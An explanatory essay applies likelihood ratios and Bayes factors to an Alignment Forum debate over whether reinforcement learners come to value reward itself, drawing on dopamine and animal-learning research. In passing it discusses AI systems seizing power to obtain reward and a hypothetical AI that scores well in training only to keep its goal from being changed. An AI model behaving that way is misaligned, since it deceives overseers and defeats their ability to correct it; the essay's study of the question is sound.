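# How to weigh an observation that both hypotheses predict, with the case of reinforcement learning and animal goals

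## The dispute, and the probability needed to follow it

An observation is evidence for one hypothesis over another when the first makes it more probable than the second does, and the evidence is stronger the more times as probable the first makes it. If both hypotheses make the observation likely, seeing it should change a person's mind only slightly, even when it fits their favoured hypothesis perfectly. This is easy to miss because people naturally ask whether a new fact fits the theory they already hold, and it may fit a rival theory almost as well.

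A dispute among AI safety researchers depended on this point. It began in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make advanced AI systems safe. Ngo argued that certain learning systems would have trouble acquiring a certain kind of goal, and he used humans as supporting evidence. Paul Christiano, Alex Turner and Vivek Hebbar joined in. They agreed that human brains learn partly by reinforcement, and that humans nevertheless care about their children, their friends and plenty of other things outside their own heads. They disagreed about how much one can infer from this about reinforcement learning in general.

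### Reward and external goals

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning in which a reward signal strengthens or weakens the tendencies that led to it. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), defines it as learning which action to take in which situation to maximize a numerical reward. Barto's shorter article of the same title describes the process as a loop. At each step, the agent receives some representation of the state of its environment and picks one of the actions available in that state. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a real number, and enters a new state. The reward measures how well things went without specifying what the agent should have done instead.

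People learn by reinforcement too, among other ways. Teaching notes from the Gureckis Lab, a psychology research group, describe people learning from patterns they observe in the world, from correction by parents and teachers, and from reinforcement, such as a good meal.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, works through a meal like this in more detail. You go out for pizza with friends after work and take a bite. The taste releases reward in your brain, which then has to determine which of your earlier thoughts and decisions to credit for it, a step RL researchers call credit assignment. Perhaps you had been thinking that it would be fun to see your friends, that the pizza shop was close by, or that it was time to get your wallet out. Those thoughts become a little more likely to occur in similar situations. None of them was about reward, so you become slightly more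 disposed to seek out friends and pizza, but not reward itself. If you had instead spent the walk there thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought and moved you slightly towards caring about reward for its own sake.

"Reward" therefore means the signal that drives the learning update, not the things in the world that usually cause it, such as the pizza or the company. Pleasure may not be the reward either. Turner says in a footnote that he does not know how pleasure relates to the brain's learning signals and doubts they are the same thing. An external goal concerns something in the world, such as a child's safety. A parent has an external goal if they would choose for the child to be safe even if they would never find out, and so would never get any reward from it.

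The two kinds of motive are hard to tell apart in everyday life, because someone who wants pizza and someone who wants the reward that pizza brings will both buy pizza. Their choices differ only in unusual situations, where a person can have one without the other. This is a large part of why the researchers had to argue about the question instead of looking up the answer.

The reward-goal hypothesis (R) is that agents that learn by reinforcement learning (RL) usually come to care about reward itself. The external-goal hypothesis (X) is that they mostly come to care about things other than reward. The observation (E) is that humans, whose brains use RL, care about many things in the world.

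### How the argument went

Ngo's opening post dates from the second half of 2022 or the first weeks of 2023, since it refers to Turner's 2022 essay and a reader's comment below it has an edit dated March 11, 2023. Turner claims in the essay that reward shapes an agent's thinking but does not express how good outcomes are, and that agents built by deep RL (RL applied to large neural networks) will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. In a note of September 18, 2023, he limited the essay's scope to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly from the rewards received and do not use a model of the world to plan ahead.

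Ngo agreed with part of this but did not go as far as Turner. He criticized accounts of the danger from AI that concentrate on systems that learn the goal of getting high reward, and named two from 2022, Ajeya Cotra's essay *Without specific countermeasures* and a paper by Cohen and colleagues, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. Ngo expected this goal to be hard to learn because reward is an abstract concept, only loosely connected with what a system observes while it acts. Such a system might base its decisions on video or text, but the reward does not usually arrive in the same stream. Enough training might eventually produce the goal, but he guessed that superhuman systems would exist well before then.

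He cited humans as support, writing that people care very little about the particular wiring that connects their reward centres to the rest of their brains. When they do want to influence it, he wrote, they are thinking of pain and pleasure, which they can observe directly. He also suggested that caring about one's children is an easier goal to learn than caring about one's genes, and that human goals in general lean strongly towards things people can directly observe. The remark about children supports X, but the one about pleasure is slightly awkward for his side, since pleasure seems much closer to reward than a child's safety is.

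Christiano thought Ngo's objection was fair against anyone who was certain that AI systems would seize power to get reward, but weak against anyone who gave it even odds. He did not see reward as remote, since it is as central as anything else in the data a system learns from. He also thought the analogy with humans failed. He rejected the view that human learning is just RL driven by a reward circuit, calling it "contrarian" and unworkable as an explanation of how people behave. Even if one accepts the analogy, it may not show much. A person's indifference to their own reward wiring resembles an AI system's indifference to the number that enters the update of its weights. The system could be indifferent to that number and still care a great deal about the score someone recorded in the dataset a moment earlier. As long as the score and the number always agree in training, it makes little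 difference which one the system cares about.

Christiano also answered the comparison with genes. He argued that a capable AI system will understand the idea of reward during training, whereas humans had no idea of genes while they were evolving. He proposed a different pair of goals, having children during one's life and leaving a legacy after one's death. People want both, even though nobody ever observes their own legacy.

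Turner replied that no one in the discussion believed human learning was "just" RL, and that the human case could be evidence about AI without that. He thought human values form mostly through RL and through further learning procedures that RL builds up, but alongside a great deal of learning by prediction and under the influence of inborn reflexes, the brain's large-scale wiring and regularities in the environment. He cited research on dopamine to show that RL plays an important part in human learning. Turner's logic seems right, because a process can have effects we can learn from even when it is one of several contributors. But a weaker form of Christiano's point still holds, because the more there is in the brain besides RL, the harder it is to say which human goals RL is responsible for.

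"This is incredibly weak evidence," Christiano answered. He argued that animals would have external goals because natural selection had shaped them over millions of generations to pursue such goals effectively, and that human brains would show signs of RL because humans learn within their lifetimes. Both facts were highly probable whatever RL tends to do, so neither gave Ngo's claim much support. They would be stronger evidence, Christiano argued, only if RL would have been much less likely to play a role in human cognition had it tended to produce agents that care about reward. He gave this consideration some weight, but not much, because a brain can use RL as one part of a more complicated system and end up with many goals besides reward. If anything, he leaned the other way, because people seemed to him to care about reward more than he would have guessed from the amount of RL a person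 can do in one lifetime.

Turner did not see why selection should explain the evidence away. He argued that many animals, notably humans, do RL, and that humans care about many things in reality, not only about the signals that update their thinking. Such caring is more likely if RL tends to make agents care about reality than if it tends not to. In the notation above, E is more probable given X than given R. He thought selection mattered only to the extent that evolution had added other brain mechanisms that account for some of the caring, which would weaken the evidence but not eliminate it.

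Christiano's next comment is the most useful in the thread because he wrote the question as a fraction. He said Turner seemed to think it improbable that humans would care about the real world if RL agents usually care about reward. Christiano thought it fairly probable. He considered E only weak evidence for X, and suggested that it should multiply the odds by less than 1.25. He also withdrew the part of his earlier comment that dealt with a different argument, in which the evidence is that evolution used RL in the first place, because Turner was not making that argument. "Human brains use RL" and "humans care about things in the world" are separate observations, and R might make only one of them surprising.

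Turner later confirmed that he thought E was improbable under R, estimating its probability at roughly 0.2. He also questioned whether selection favours people who care about the world over people who care only about the rewards they get from it. Hebbar asked whether someone who cared only about those rewards would sacrifice themselves for their children. Turner conceded that they probably wouldn't, and counted this as a modest point against his own position.

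Turner and Christiano disagree less than the phrase "incredibly weak" suggests. Both think E favours X, but they disagree about whether E is almost as probable under R as under X.

### Prior odds, likelihoods and posterior odds

A medical test with made-up figures illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, 100 have some disease. The test comes back positive for 90 of those 100 and for 891 (9%) of the 9,900 healthy people. If someone from the town tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease?

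Before the test, the odds that this person is ill are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. Odds are one probability divided by another, and the odds before a new observation are called the prior odds. A likelihood is the probability of the observation if a given hypothesis is true, so a positive result has a likelihood of 0.90 if the person is ill and 0.09 if they are healthy. (The two need not add up to 1, because each assumes a different hypothesis.) Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is 10. Multiplying the prior odds by 10 gives the posterior odds, 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%. Counting people gives the same answer, since 981 people in the town would test positive and 90 of them are ill.

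The rule is that posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. For the two hypotheses about RL it reads:

P(X|E) / P(R|E) = [P(X) / P(R)] × [P(E|X) / P(E|R)]

Here P(X|E) means the probability of X given that one has observed E, and P(E|X) means the probability of E if X is true. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, which gives P(X|E) as P(E|X) × P(X) / P(E), and gives the matching expression for R. Dividing the first expression by the second cancels P(E). This helps because P(E) is the overall probability of the observation, across all possible hypotheses, and people rarely have a good estimate of it.

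Now suppose the evidence is tiredness instead of a positive test, and that 90% of people with the disease feel tired, as do 80% of healthy people. Tiredness fits the disease as well as the positive test did, at 90%. But the likelihood ratio is now 0.90 / 0.80, or 1.125, so the posterior odds are 1.125 to 99, and the probability of disease rises only from 1% to about 1.1%. A doctor would be right to say that a patient with the disease would probably be tired, but the tiredness is almost no evidence that the patient has it.

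| Observation | Probability if ill | Probability if healthy | Likelihood ratio | Probability of disease afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 0.90 | 0.09 | 10 | 9% |
| Tired | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.125 | 1.1% |
| Not tired | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.5% |

The last row shows that a missing symptom can count for more than a present one. Only 10% of ill people feel no tiredness, compared with 20% of healthy people, so learning that a patient isn't tired halves the odds that they are ill. An observation that both hypotheses make likely is weak evidence, but its absence can be much stronger evidence.

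The likelihood ratio also doesn't depend on the prior odds. If the patient had started at even odds of being ill, perhaps because the whole family had caught the disease, the positive test alone would have raised the probability to 91% and the tiredness alone would have raised it to 53%. The likelihood ratios would still be 10 and 1.125. So two people can disagree strongly about whether X is true and agree about how much E supports it. They can also both believe X even though one bases that belief on E and the other thinks E hardly matters. Ngo had reasons unrelated to humans for doubting that systems learn to want reward, and whether those reasons are good doesn't affect the likelihood ratio for E.

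In these terms, Turner argues that P(E|X) / P(E|R) is greater than 1, and Christiano replies that it is only slightly greater than 1. A ratio above 1 means the evidence favours X. (Christiano wrote the fraction with R on top.) Most of the dispute is about P(E|R), the probability that humans would have ended up caring about the world even if RL agents usually care about reward.

A clinic can measure its two percentages by testing people whose condition it already knows. No one can do the same for E, because humans evolved only once and we can't observe other worlds where R is known to be true to see what humans there care about. A value for P(E|R) therefore has to be argued for from knowledge of brains, natural selection and learning. Turner and Christiano know much the same things about these subjects and still arrived at different values, which leaves open how large the likelihood ratio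 is and how one could find out.

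## Stating the hypotheses and the observation

Christiano and Turner may give different probabilities because they disagree about brains and evolution, or because they have different events in mind. The statement "Humans care about the world although RL agents usually care about reward" doesn't specify which learning systems count as RL, whether someone who would rather have the pleasure of pizza than the pizza cares about reward, or whether "usually" means 55% of the time or 99%. P(E|R) has no definite value until someone settles these points.

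Statisticians distinguish simple hypotheses from composite ones. A simple hypothesis, such as "this coin lands heads 70% of the time", fixes the probability of every possible result. A composite hypothesis, such as "this coin favours heads", covers many simple ones, so it gives no single probability of heads. Bickel (2014), in *Model fusion and multiple testing in the likelihood paradigm*, points out that Edwards and Royall, two statisticians who used the likelihood ratio to measure evidence, carefully limited it to simple hypotheses. For a composite hypothesis, we can average the probabilities given by the simple ones. If the coin is equally likely to be a 60% coin or a 90% coin, the average probability of heads is 75%. A ratio of such averages is called a Bayes factor, and it always depends partly on someone's opinion about how likely each simple hypothesis is.

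We have to average over the versions of R and of X, so anyone who offers a value for P(E|R) is also expressing a view about which versions of R are plausible. Bickel avoids averaging by judging each composite hypothesis by the version that fits the data best, but that wouldn't work here. One version of R is that RL agents usually care about reward and humans are a reliable exception, which makes E certain. Some version of X also makes E certain, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. It would still be 1 if humans cared only about reward.

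### What R and X have to specify

As worded so far, R and X can both be true, because agents could care about both reward and their children. For the hypotheses to compete, they have to be about which motive prevails when an agent can't satisfy both.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For a person, this might mean choosing the reward of eating pizza over the pizza itself. The test depends only on choices, so an agent can pass it without explicitly representing reward. This makes it convenient for animals and neural networks, whose goals we can't simply read off their wiring.

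The drawback is that the test doesn't distinguish wanting reward for its own sake from wanting it as a means. Imagine an AI system that wants to cover the world in gardens and works out that training will alter this goal unless it scores well. It would choose reward over the task throughout training and pass Turner's test, although it has no interest in reward beyond what reward does for gardens. Partway through the exchange, Ngo separated three kinds of goal that a system might have:

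- a long-term goal other than reward, which leads the system to seek reward as a means;
- reward for its own sake, but only within the current episode (one run of a task);
- reward for its own sake across all episodes.

Ngo thought either or both of the first two were plausible and was sceptical only of a lasting desire for reward across episodes, so his claim is much narrower than X. If most RL agents wanted reward for its own sake within the current episode, R would be true and Ngo could still be right.

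Pleasure is hard to classify. Turner guesses in a footnote that most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Presumably most of them would not give up their child's safety for the pleasant belief that the child is safe. The same person can therefore pass the test for food and fail it for family. Whether passing it for food shows that people care about reward depends on how closely pleasure is tied to the learning signal. Ngo treated pleasure as one of the observable things people want instead of reward, while Christiano brought up people's attitude to pleasure when discussing how much they care about reward. The calculations below follow Christiano and count a desire for pleasure itself as caring about reward, which is the less favourable choice for X.

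The meaning of "RL" matters just as much. AIXI, a theoretical agent, is defined to maximize reward, so R is trivially true of it. Value iteration, a standard textbook method, comes close. It keeps an estimate of future reward for every possible state and repeatedly updates each estimate from the neighbouring ones, until a large reward anywhere has affected the estimates everywhere. Turner illustrates this with an agent that crosses the world to take cocaine because the reward there is very high. He argues that the mathematical guarantees behind such behaviour depend on conditions that real agents don't meet. For example, an agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself. His own claim is about policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, and even for these he allows that the details might matter. Training on a broad range of tasks could strengthen thoughts about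 reward, because the tasks have reward in common, but it would strengthen interest in the tasks equally.

A broad definition of RL is the better choice here, because the researchers were arguing about how much evidence the human example provides, and humans count as RL agents under that definition. Restricting R and X to policy-gradient methods would make them fairly precise, but human brains don't obviously run any such method, so E would bear on the hypotheses only by analogy. The broad definition does group very different algorithms under one word. Christiano mentioned that the discussion used "RL" quite loosely, and gave this as a reason to expect a smaller update about neural networks.

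With these choices made, R is the hypothesis that in more than half of the kinds of agent that learn by RL in a varied world, and can tell reward apart from its usual causes, the desire for reward for its own sake outweighs the agent's other goals when they conflict. X is the hypothesis that in more than half of them the other goals outweigh it. ("Kinds of agent" is still vague, since nobody has a principled way of counting them.)

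"More than half" makes both hypotheses composite, meaning that each allows a range of values. Let r be the share of RL agents in which reward prevails, and suppose that humans are a random draw from all RL agents and that reward doesn't prevail in them. The probability of this observation is 1 − r. If X means that r is 0.4 and R means that r is 0.6, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If they mean 0.05 and 0.95, the ratio is 19. If every value below one half is equally likely under X and every value above it is equally likely under R, the average probabilities of the observation are 0.75 and 0.25, and the ratio is 3. None of these ratios is an estimate, because natural selection shaped humans and they are not a random draw. But two people who agreed about everything except the meaning of "usually" could arrive at likelihood ratios that differ by more than a factor of ten.

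### Three observations in one sentence

The observation needs the same treatment. "Humans, whose brains use RL, care about many things in the world" could refer to the fact that brains use RL, to the fact that humans have external goals, or to the fact that humans have external goals given that their brains use RL. Call the use of RL in brains A and the external goals B. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of A and B together is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Applying this under each hypothesis and dividing gives

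P(A and B|X) / P(A and B|R) = [P(A|X) / P(A|R)] × [P(B|A, X) / P(B|A, R)]

so the ratio for the pair is the product of two ratios, one for brains using RL and one for what RL-using brains turned out to want.

Some illustrative numbers show how much the choice matters. Suppose A has probability 0.90 under X and 0.75 under R, and B given A has probability 0.98 under X and 0.80 under R. Suppose also that if brains did not use RL, humans would have external goals with probability 0.95 under either hypothesis, since neither would then apply.

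| Observation | Probability under X | Probability under R | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brains use RL | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Humans have external goals | 0.977 | 0.8375 | 1.17 |
| Humans have external goals, given that brains use RL | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.225 |
| Both facts together | 0.882 | 0.60 | 1.47 |

External goals are slightly weaker evidence for someone who doesn't know that brains use RL, because human goals might come from something other than RL. The two facts together are stronger evidence than either alone.

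The use of RL in brains could favour X because evolution favours animals that find food, avoid predators and raise young. If RL tended to produce animals that cared mainly about their own reward signals, it would have been a worse way to produce animals that do these things, and evolution might have relied on it less. Christiano at first took Turner to be making this argument, then set it aside. The argument concerns the first ratio in the formula. Turner took it as given that brains use RL and asked what follows from their owners' goals, which is the second ratio. Someone who raises their estimate of the second ratio because "evolution wouldn't have used RL", and then also multiplies by the first, has counted the same consideration twice.

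Christiano thinks the first ratio is close to 1 because RL can be one part of a more complicated system. This also affects the second ratio. If R is true and evolution used RL anyway, that is some evidence that evolution could keep reward-seeking under control, in which case humans would be likely to have external goals. P(B|A, R) should therefore be higher than R alone would suggest. Turner's estimate of roughly 0.2 for the probability of E under R is plausible only if evolution had little control over which goals its RL systems developed.

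In the rest of the argument, E means B given A, that is, people's goals, taking it as known that their brains use RL. Whether A and B are true as stated is a question for neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour.

### Coarse and fine descriptions

"Humans have external goals" is a coarse description. It is true of a species that cares only about the world, and equally true of one that cares about the world a little and about reward a great deal. Suppose we distinguish three outcomes, with probabilities again made up for the example:

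| What humans care about | Probability under X | Probability under R | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| External goals only | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Both external goals and reward | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Reward only | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.1 |

Humans have some external goals. If that is all we know, we add the first two rows and get 0.98 under X and 0.80 under R, a ratio of about 1.2 in favour of X. But humans also care about reward. If we include that fact, only the middle row applies, and the evidence favours R by 0.70/0.48, or about 1.5.

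The coarse ratio is an average of the ratios it covers, weighted by how likely each outcome is under R. Of the 0.80 probability of "some external goals" under R, one eighth is for external goals only and seven eighths is for the mixture, so the average is 1/8 × 5 + 7/8 × 0.69, or about 1.2. The coarse description favours X only because it includes the possibility that humans have no interest in reward, which would be strong evidence for X but which everyday experience of people rules out.

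Even Turner rules it out, writing in *Reward is not the optimization target* that some people value reward strongly and many seem to value it weakly. He calls this the strongest remaining evidence that RL agents can come to value reward for its own sake. Christiano remarks that humans care about reward more than he would have guessed from the amount of RL in one lifetime, which amounts to a claim that the finer observation favours R. His explanation weakens this claim somewhat, since he suspected that systems other than RL play a significant part in people's conscious attitude to pleasure. If so, some of people's interest in reward does not come from RL, and the probability of the mixture under X would be higher than 0.48.

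A finer description can reverse the result again. We can split the mixed outcome by which motive usually prevails. Suppose that "mixed, with external goals prevailing" has probability 0.40 under X and 0.25 under R, while "mixed, with reward prevailing" has 0.08 and 0.45. If humans belong in the first group, the evidence favours X by a factor of 1.6. Turner can therefore accept everything in the previous paragraph and still be right about the direction if people's interest in reward is mostly weak, but nobody in the thread tried to measure how strong it is.

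The requirement of total evidence, usually associated with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, rules out stopping at whichever description suits one's case. *Critical notice Sober*, a review of a book by the philosopher of science Elliott Sober, states it as the principle that one should take all the observational evidence into account when assessing a hypothesis. *More on Fine-Tuning & the Multiverse* (2022) illustrates it with an example adapted from the philosopher Paul Draper, in which a lawyer tells a jury that Jack carries a knife around with him but doesn't mention that it's a butter knife. The statement is true, but it misleads the jury because "a knife" also describes far more dangerous objects. "Humans have external goals" can mislead in the same way.

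Epstein (2016) disputes the rule in *The Fine-Tuning Argument and the Requirement of Total Evidence*, arguing that extra detail can destroy good evidence. Suppose a lake contains either mostly large fish or mostly small ones, and you net a large fish. This should make you think that most of the fish are large. But if you name the fish Asha, you can also say that you caught Asha, and your chance of catching Asha was the same whatever size the other fish are. This more specific description seems to remove the evidence. Epstein concludes that we should describe an outcome only in terms that were salient before we observed it, so we can use "large" but not "Asha".

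I don't think the example needs a new rule, because you learned both that you caught Asha and that she is large. Suppose 80% of the fish are large on one hypothesis and 20% on the other. Any given fish is then four times as likely to be large on the first hypothesis, and the chance of netting that fish is the same on both, so "you caught Asha, and she is large" still favours the first by a factor of 4. The observation stops favouring the first hypothesis only if you treat Asha's size as already known.

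Epstein's advice is still good practice, because people who choose their categories after looking at the data can usually find a description that favours the hypothesis they like. We have already observed humans, so we can't choose categories for their goals in advance, but we can at least write down the outcomes and their probabilities under X and R before deciding which outcome describes humans. The description can leave out any detail that is equally probable under both hypotheses, given everything already included. People's preference for pizza over turnips, for example, is part of the total evidence about human goals, but it favours neither R nor X.

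### Whether the question suits probabilities at all

Ngo has a more basic objection to this kind of calculation. Elsewhere on the same page of short posts, he wrote that "bayesian rationalism is a bad way to think about complex issues". He rejects the view that we should ideally reason by giving each proposition a credence and updating credences with Bayes' theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* defines a credence as a degree of belief.

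His essay *Why I'm not a Bayesian* gives two main arguments. The first is that propositions in ordinary language are rarely just true or false. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and a claim that a shop is 500 metres away may be approximately true but not exactly true. The second is that we understand complicated subjects through models, such as a model of the weather or of a friend's personality, which we can't easily break up into propositions. Most of the work in science lies in building such models, and Bayes' theorem is almost no help with that. Physicists have long tried to reconcile quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, and he argues that they would have succeeded many times over if each doctorate in the field had supplied a single bit of usable evidence (a likelihood ratio of 2). He would keep Bayesian reasoning for cases where we already have all the relevant hypotheses,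 exactly one of them is exactly true, and we only need to find out which.

R and X are not such a case. Both could be partly true, as the overlap in their original wording showed, and both are rough summaries of what might happen in many learning systems.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gave the best reply in the comments below the essay. He agreed that people should think with large models, but denied that this requires degrees of truth. When a word is ambiguous, a Bayesian can assign probabilities to its possible meanings. When a claim is approximate, the useful question is how large the error is, measured in metres if the claim is about the distance to a shop. Ngo objected that there may be no fact about what a speaker meant. If a friend predicts that humanity will be extinct in 100 years and has never thought about people uploading their minds to computers, the friend's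 thoughts don't determine whether uploaded people count. Wentworth answered that a variable in a Bayesian model may stay uncertain even when one knows every physical fact. His example was the temperature of an ideal gas, which in the standard model remains slightly uncertain even after one has measured the velocity of every particle.

I find Wentworth more convincing about approximation than about meaning, and Ngo's own example of the Earth shows why. If "the Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, then "every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre" ought to be mostly true too, but it sounds absurd because there are mountains. Stating the tolerance removes the difficulty, since both claims are true to within 1%. Replacing "usually" with the share r does the same for R and X. We then don't have to decide whether "RL agents usually care about reward" is 70% true, because each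 value of r gives a probability for the observation.

The other half of Ngo's objection, that the list of hypotheses may leave out the right one, still applies. Defining R and X more precisely won't reveal the omission. Perhaps RL has no general tendency either way, and whichever motive an agent happens to acquire first prevents it from acquiring the others. Turner relies on something like this when he argues that an agent that already cares about putting trash away will avoid turning itself into one that cares about reward. The likelihood ratio would still correctly compare X with R, but the odds would no longer translate directly into probabilities. Posterior odds of 3 to 1 for X over R make X 75% likely if one of the two must be true. If there is a 40% chance that neither is, the same odds make X 45% likely and R 15%.

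## Checking the facts about brains and animal goals

Nobody in the exchange doubted that people and animals repeat actions that have had good results. More than a century ago, the psychologist Edward Thorndike watched cats solve puzzles and concluded that pleasant results make an action more likely and unpleasant results make it less likely. Under the broad definition of RL above, this nearly establishes A, the claim that brains use RL. But the definition also includes a reward signal, and behaviour alone can't show where in the brain to find one. Neuroscientists have proposed short bursts of the chemical dopamine as a candidate.

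### Dopamine and the reward prediction error

Many RL algorithms learn from the difference between the reward an agent receives and the reward it expected. This difference is the reward prediction error. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, illustrates it with a mouse that hears a sound and then gets some cheese. Let V(sound) be the total reward the mouse expects once it has heard the sound, and V(cheese) the further reward it expects after the cheese. If r is the reward from the cheese itself, the error δ is

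δ = [r + V(cheese)] − V(sound)

Suppose that r is 1 and that nothing good follows the cheese, so V(cheese) is 0. On the first trial the sound means nothing to the mouse, so V(sound) is also 0 and the error is 1. Adding the error to V(sound) raises it to 1. (Most algorithms add only a fraction of the error. With a tenth, V(sound) would be 0.1 after one trial and 0.19 after two, and it would approach 1 after a few dozen.)

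On the next trial the cheese causes no error, because the mouse gets what it expected. The error now comes at the start of the sound, when the mouse goes from expecting nothing to expecting a reward of 1. If the experimenter plays the sound and withholds the cheese, the error when the cheese was due is 0 − 1, or −1.

In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that many dopamine neurons in the midbrains of macaque monkeys fire in almost exactly this pattern. The neurons fired more when an unexpected reward or a cue for reward appeared, and less when an expected reward failed to arrive. A fully expected reward did not change their firing. Dudhabhate and Costa report in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026) that 55% to 80% of the recorded neurons showed this pattern. They consider the result one of the most replicated in neuroscience, confirmed in several species, including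 humans.

Dopamine neurons might fire in step with the error and still have no effect on learning. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues tested this in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (2013), using a phenomenon called blocking. Once a rat has learned that a tone means sugar water, it learns little about a lamp that comes on with the tone, because the sugar water is no longer a surprise. The researchers used rats whose dopamine neurons they could switch on with a laser, and trained them first with the tone alone, then with the tone and lamp together. In the second stage, they stimulated the neurons for one second as the sugar water arrived, producing a burst of dopamine when the natural error would have been close to zero.

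When the lamp later came on by itself, these rats spent more time at the drinking port on the first test trial than either of two comparison groups. One group got the laser but lacked the gene that made their neurons respond to it, and the other got the stimulation between trials. The effect was modest, and the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance when averaged over all three test trials. The result was clearer in a second experiment, in which Steinberg and colleagues replaced the sugar water with plain water. Rats normally lose interest quickly after this change, but those that received stimulation with the water kept returning to the port. They were still quicker to go there the next day, without any stimulation.

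This fits Turner's account of the pizza. The burst strengthened the rats' tendency to go to a port when a lamp came on, and the lamp and the port are things in the world. This result doesn't show whether the rats also came to want the burst.

### A rival account of dopamine

On the standard account, an animal learns forwards, by predicting how much reward will follow a cue and correcting the prediction when it is wrong. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposed that animals learn backwards instead. When something important happens, such as a drink of sugar water, the animal searches its memory for whatever came before it more often than chance would explain. On this account, dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. The proposal also reproduces many of the classic results, including blocking, so Jeong and colleagues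 designed eleven tests for which the two accounts predict different results. They ran the tests in mice and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, where the evidence for prediction errors was strongest.

In the simplest test, experimenters gave sugar water at random times, about every 12 seconds on average, to mice that had never tasted it in a laboratory. If dopamine carries a prediction error, the dopamine response should start high and fall slightly as the mice come to expect sugar there. It rose in every mouse, even though the mice licked eagerly from the first drop. In another test, mice received a first cue, then a second cue, then the reward, and the experimenters suppressed dopamine between the second cue and the reward. On the standard account, this should have prevented learning, but every mouse learned.

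Jeong and colleagues concluded that dopamine release in this region doesn't carry the standard prediction error. They admitted that they couldn't rule out every version of the standard account, because researchers can choose how to assume the animal divides time into states, and some choice might fit the data. Their own algorithm also contains prediction errors, which are about how often events occur.

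The argument has continued since then. Dopamine sometimes climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which is odd for a prediction error. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, found that in mice this happens only when the pauses between trials are short compared with the trials. Qian and colleagues had given animals extra rewards without the original cue. These rewards weakened the cue's effect more when they came unannounced than when they followed a different cue, which Qian and colleagues took as support for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that the animals may have treated the two cues as equivalent, in which case the second cue would have protected the first. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the standard theory significantly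 or to abandon it.

None of this casts much doubt on A in its broad sense, because in the backward account, too, rewards start the learning that leads an animal to seek them out again. The dispute matters more for the claim that brains and artificial systems run the same algorithm.

Another finding fits A less well. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, stimulated dopamine neurons in rats that were learning which events go together. The rats learned to associate the cues with whatever came next, even when this was another cue with no value, but the cues themselves did not become valuable to them. If dopamine helps animals learn any regularity, even ones unrelated to reward, "reward signal" is a misleading name for it, and RL explains less of what brains do than the recordings suggest. Turner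 had allowed for this when he wrote that human values form alongside a lot of learning by prediction.

### Acting for a particular outcome

A rat may press a lever for food because it wants the food, or it may press without any goal because reinforcement has strengthened the act of pressing. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson published an experiment that distinguishes between these explanations. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind free. They then made one kind unpleasant by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea, a procedure called outcome devaluation. When they gave the rats the lever again, they withheld the pellets so that the rats couldn't learn what pressing would now bring. The rats pressed less if they had come to dislike the pellet they had worked for than if they had come to dislike the free one.

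The rats must therefore have known which pellet the lever produced, and whether they pressed it depended on how much they now wanted that pellet. Later experiments found that rats with a lot of training sometimes keep pressing anyway, so an action can begin as the pursuit of a goal and become a habit. Researchers have also weakened the connection between an action and its outcome to see how animals and people respond. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* reviews this work and reports that similar brain regions are involved in rodents and humans.

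Devaluation shows that animals have goals, but it isn't evidence for X because it doesn't show whether those goals are external. The nausea made the pellets less rewarding as well as less attractive, so a rat that planned ahead and cared only about reward would have stopped pressing, just as a rat that wanted the pellets themselves would.

### Working for the signal

Self-stimulation is more informative, because it gives an animal something like reward without any of the usual causes of reward. In 1954 Olds and Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a small electric current into certain parts of their brains. About a decade later, Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats one hour a day in which they could press for food or for current, with no other food available. Some of the rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour pressing for current that they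 began to starve.

An electrode excites many kinds of cell, so these experiments alone don't show that the rats were working for dopamine. More precise methods do implicate dopamine. According to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019), electrical or optical stimulation of dopamine neurons is enough to teach animals to press levers, poke their noses into holes and prefer particular places. *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction* also found that stimulating these neurons at the time of reward can be enough to start and maintain reward-seeking.

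The starving rats chose reward without food over food without reward, so they pass Turner's test for a reward optimizer, at least in that cage. This is the best animal evidence for R, but it is weaker than it looks because ordinary reinforcement would produce the same behaviour in a rat with no interest in reward. Each press brings a burst, which strengthens the habit of pressing. The rat may want the lever rather than the reward, much as a person wants pizza.

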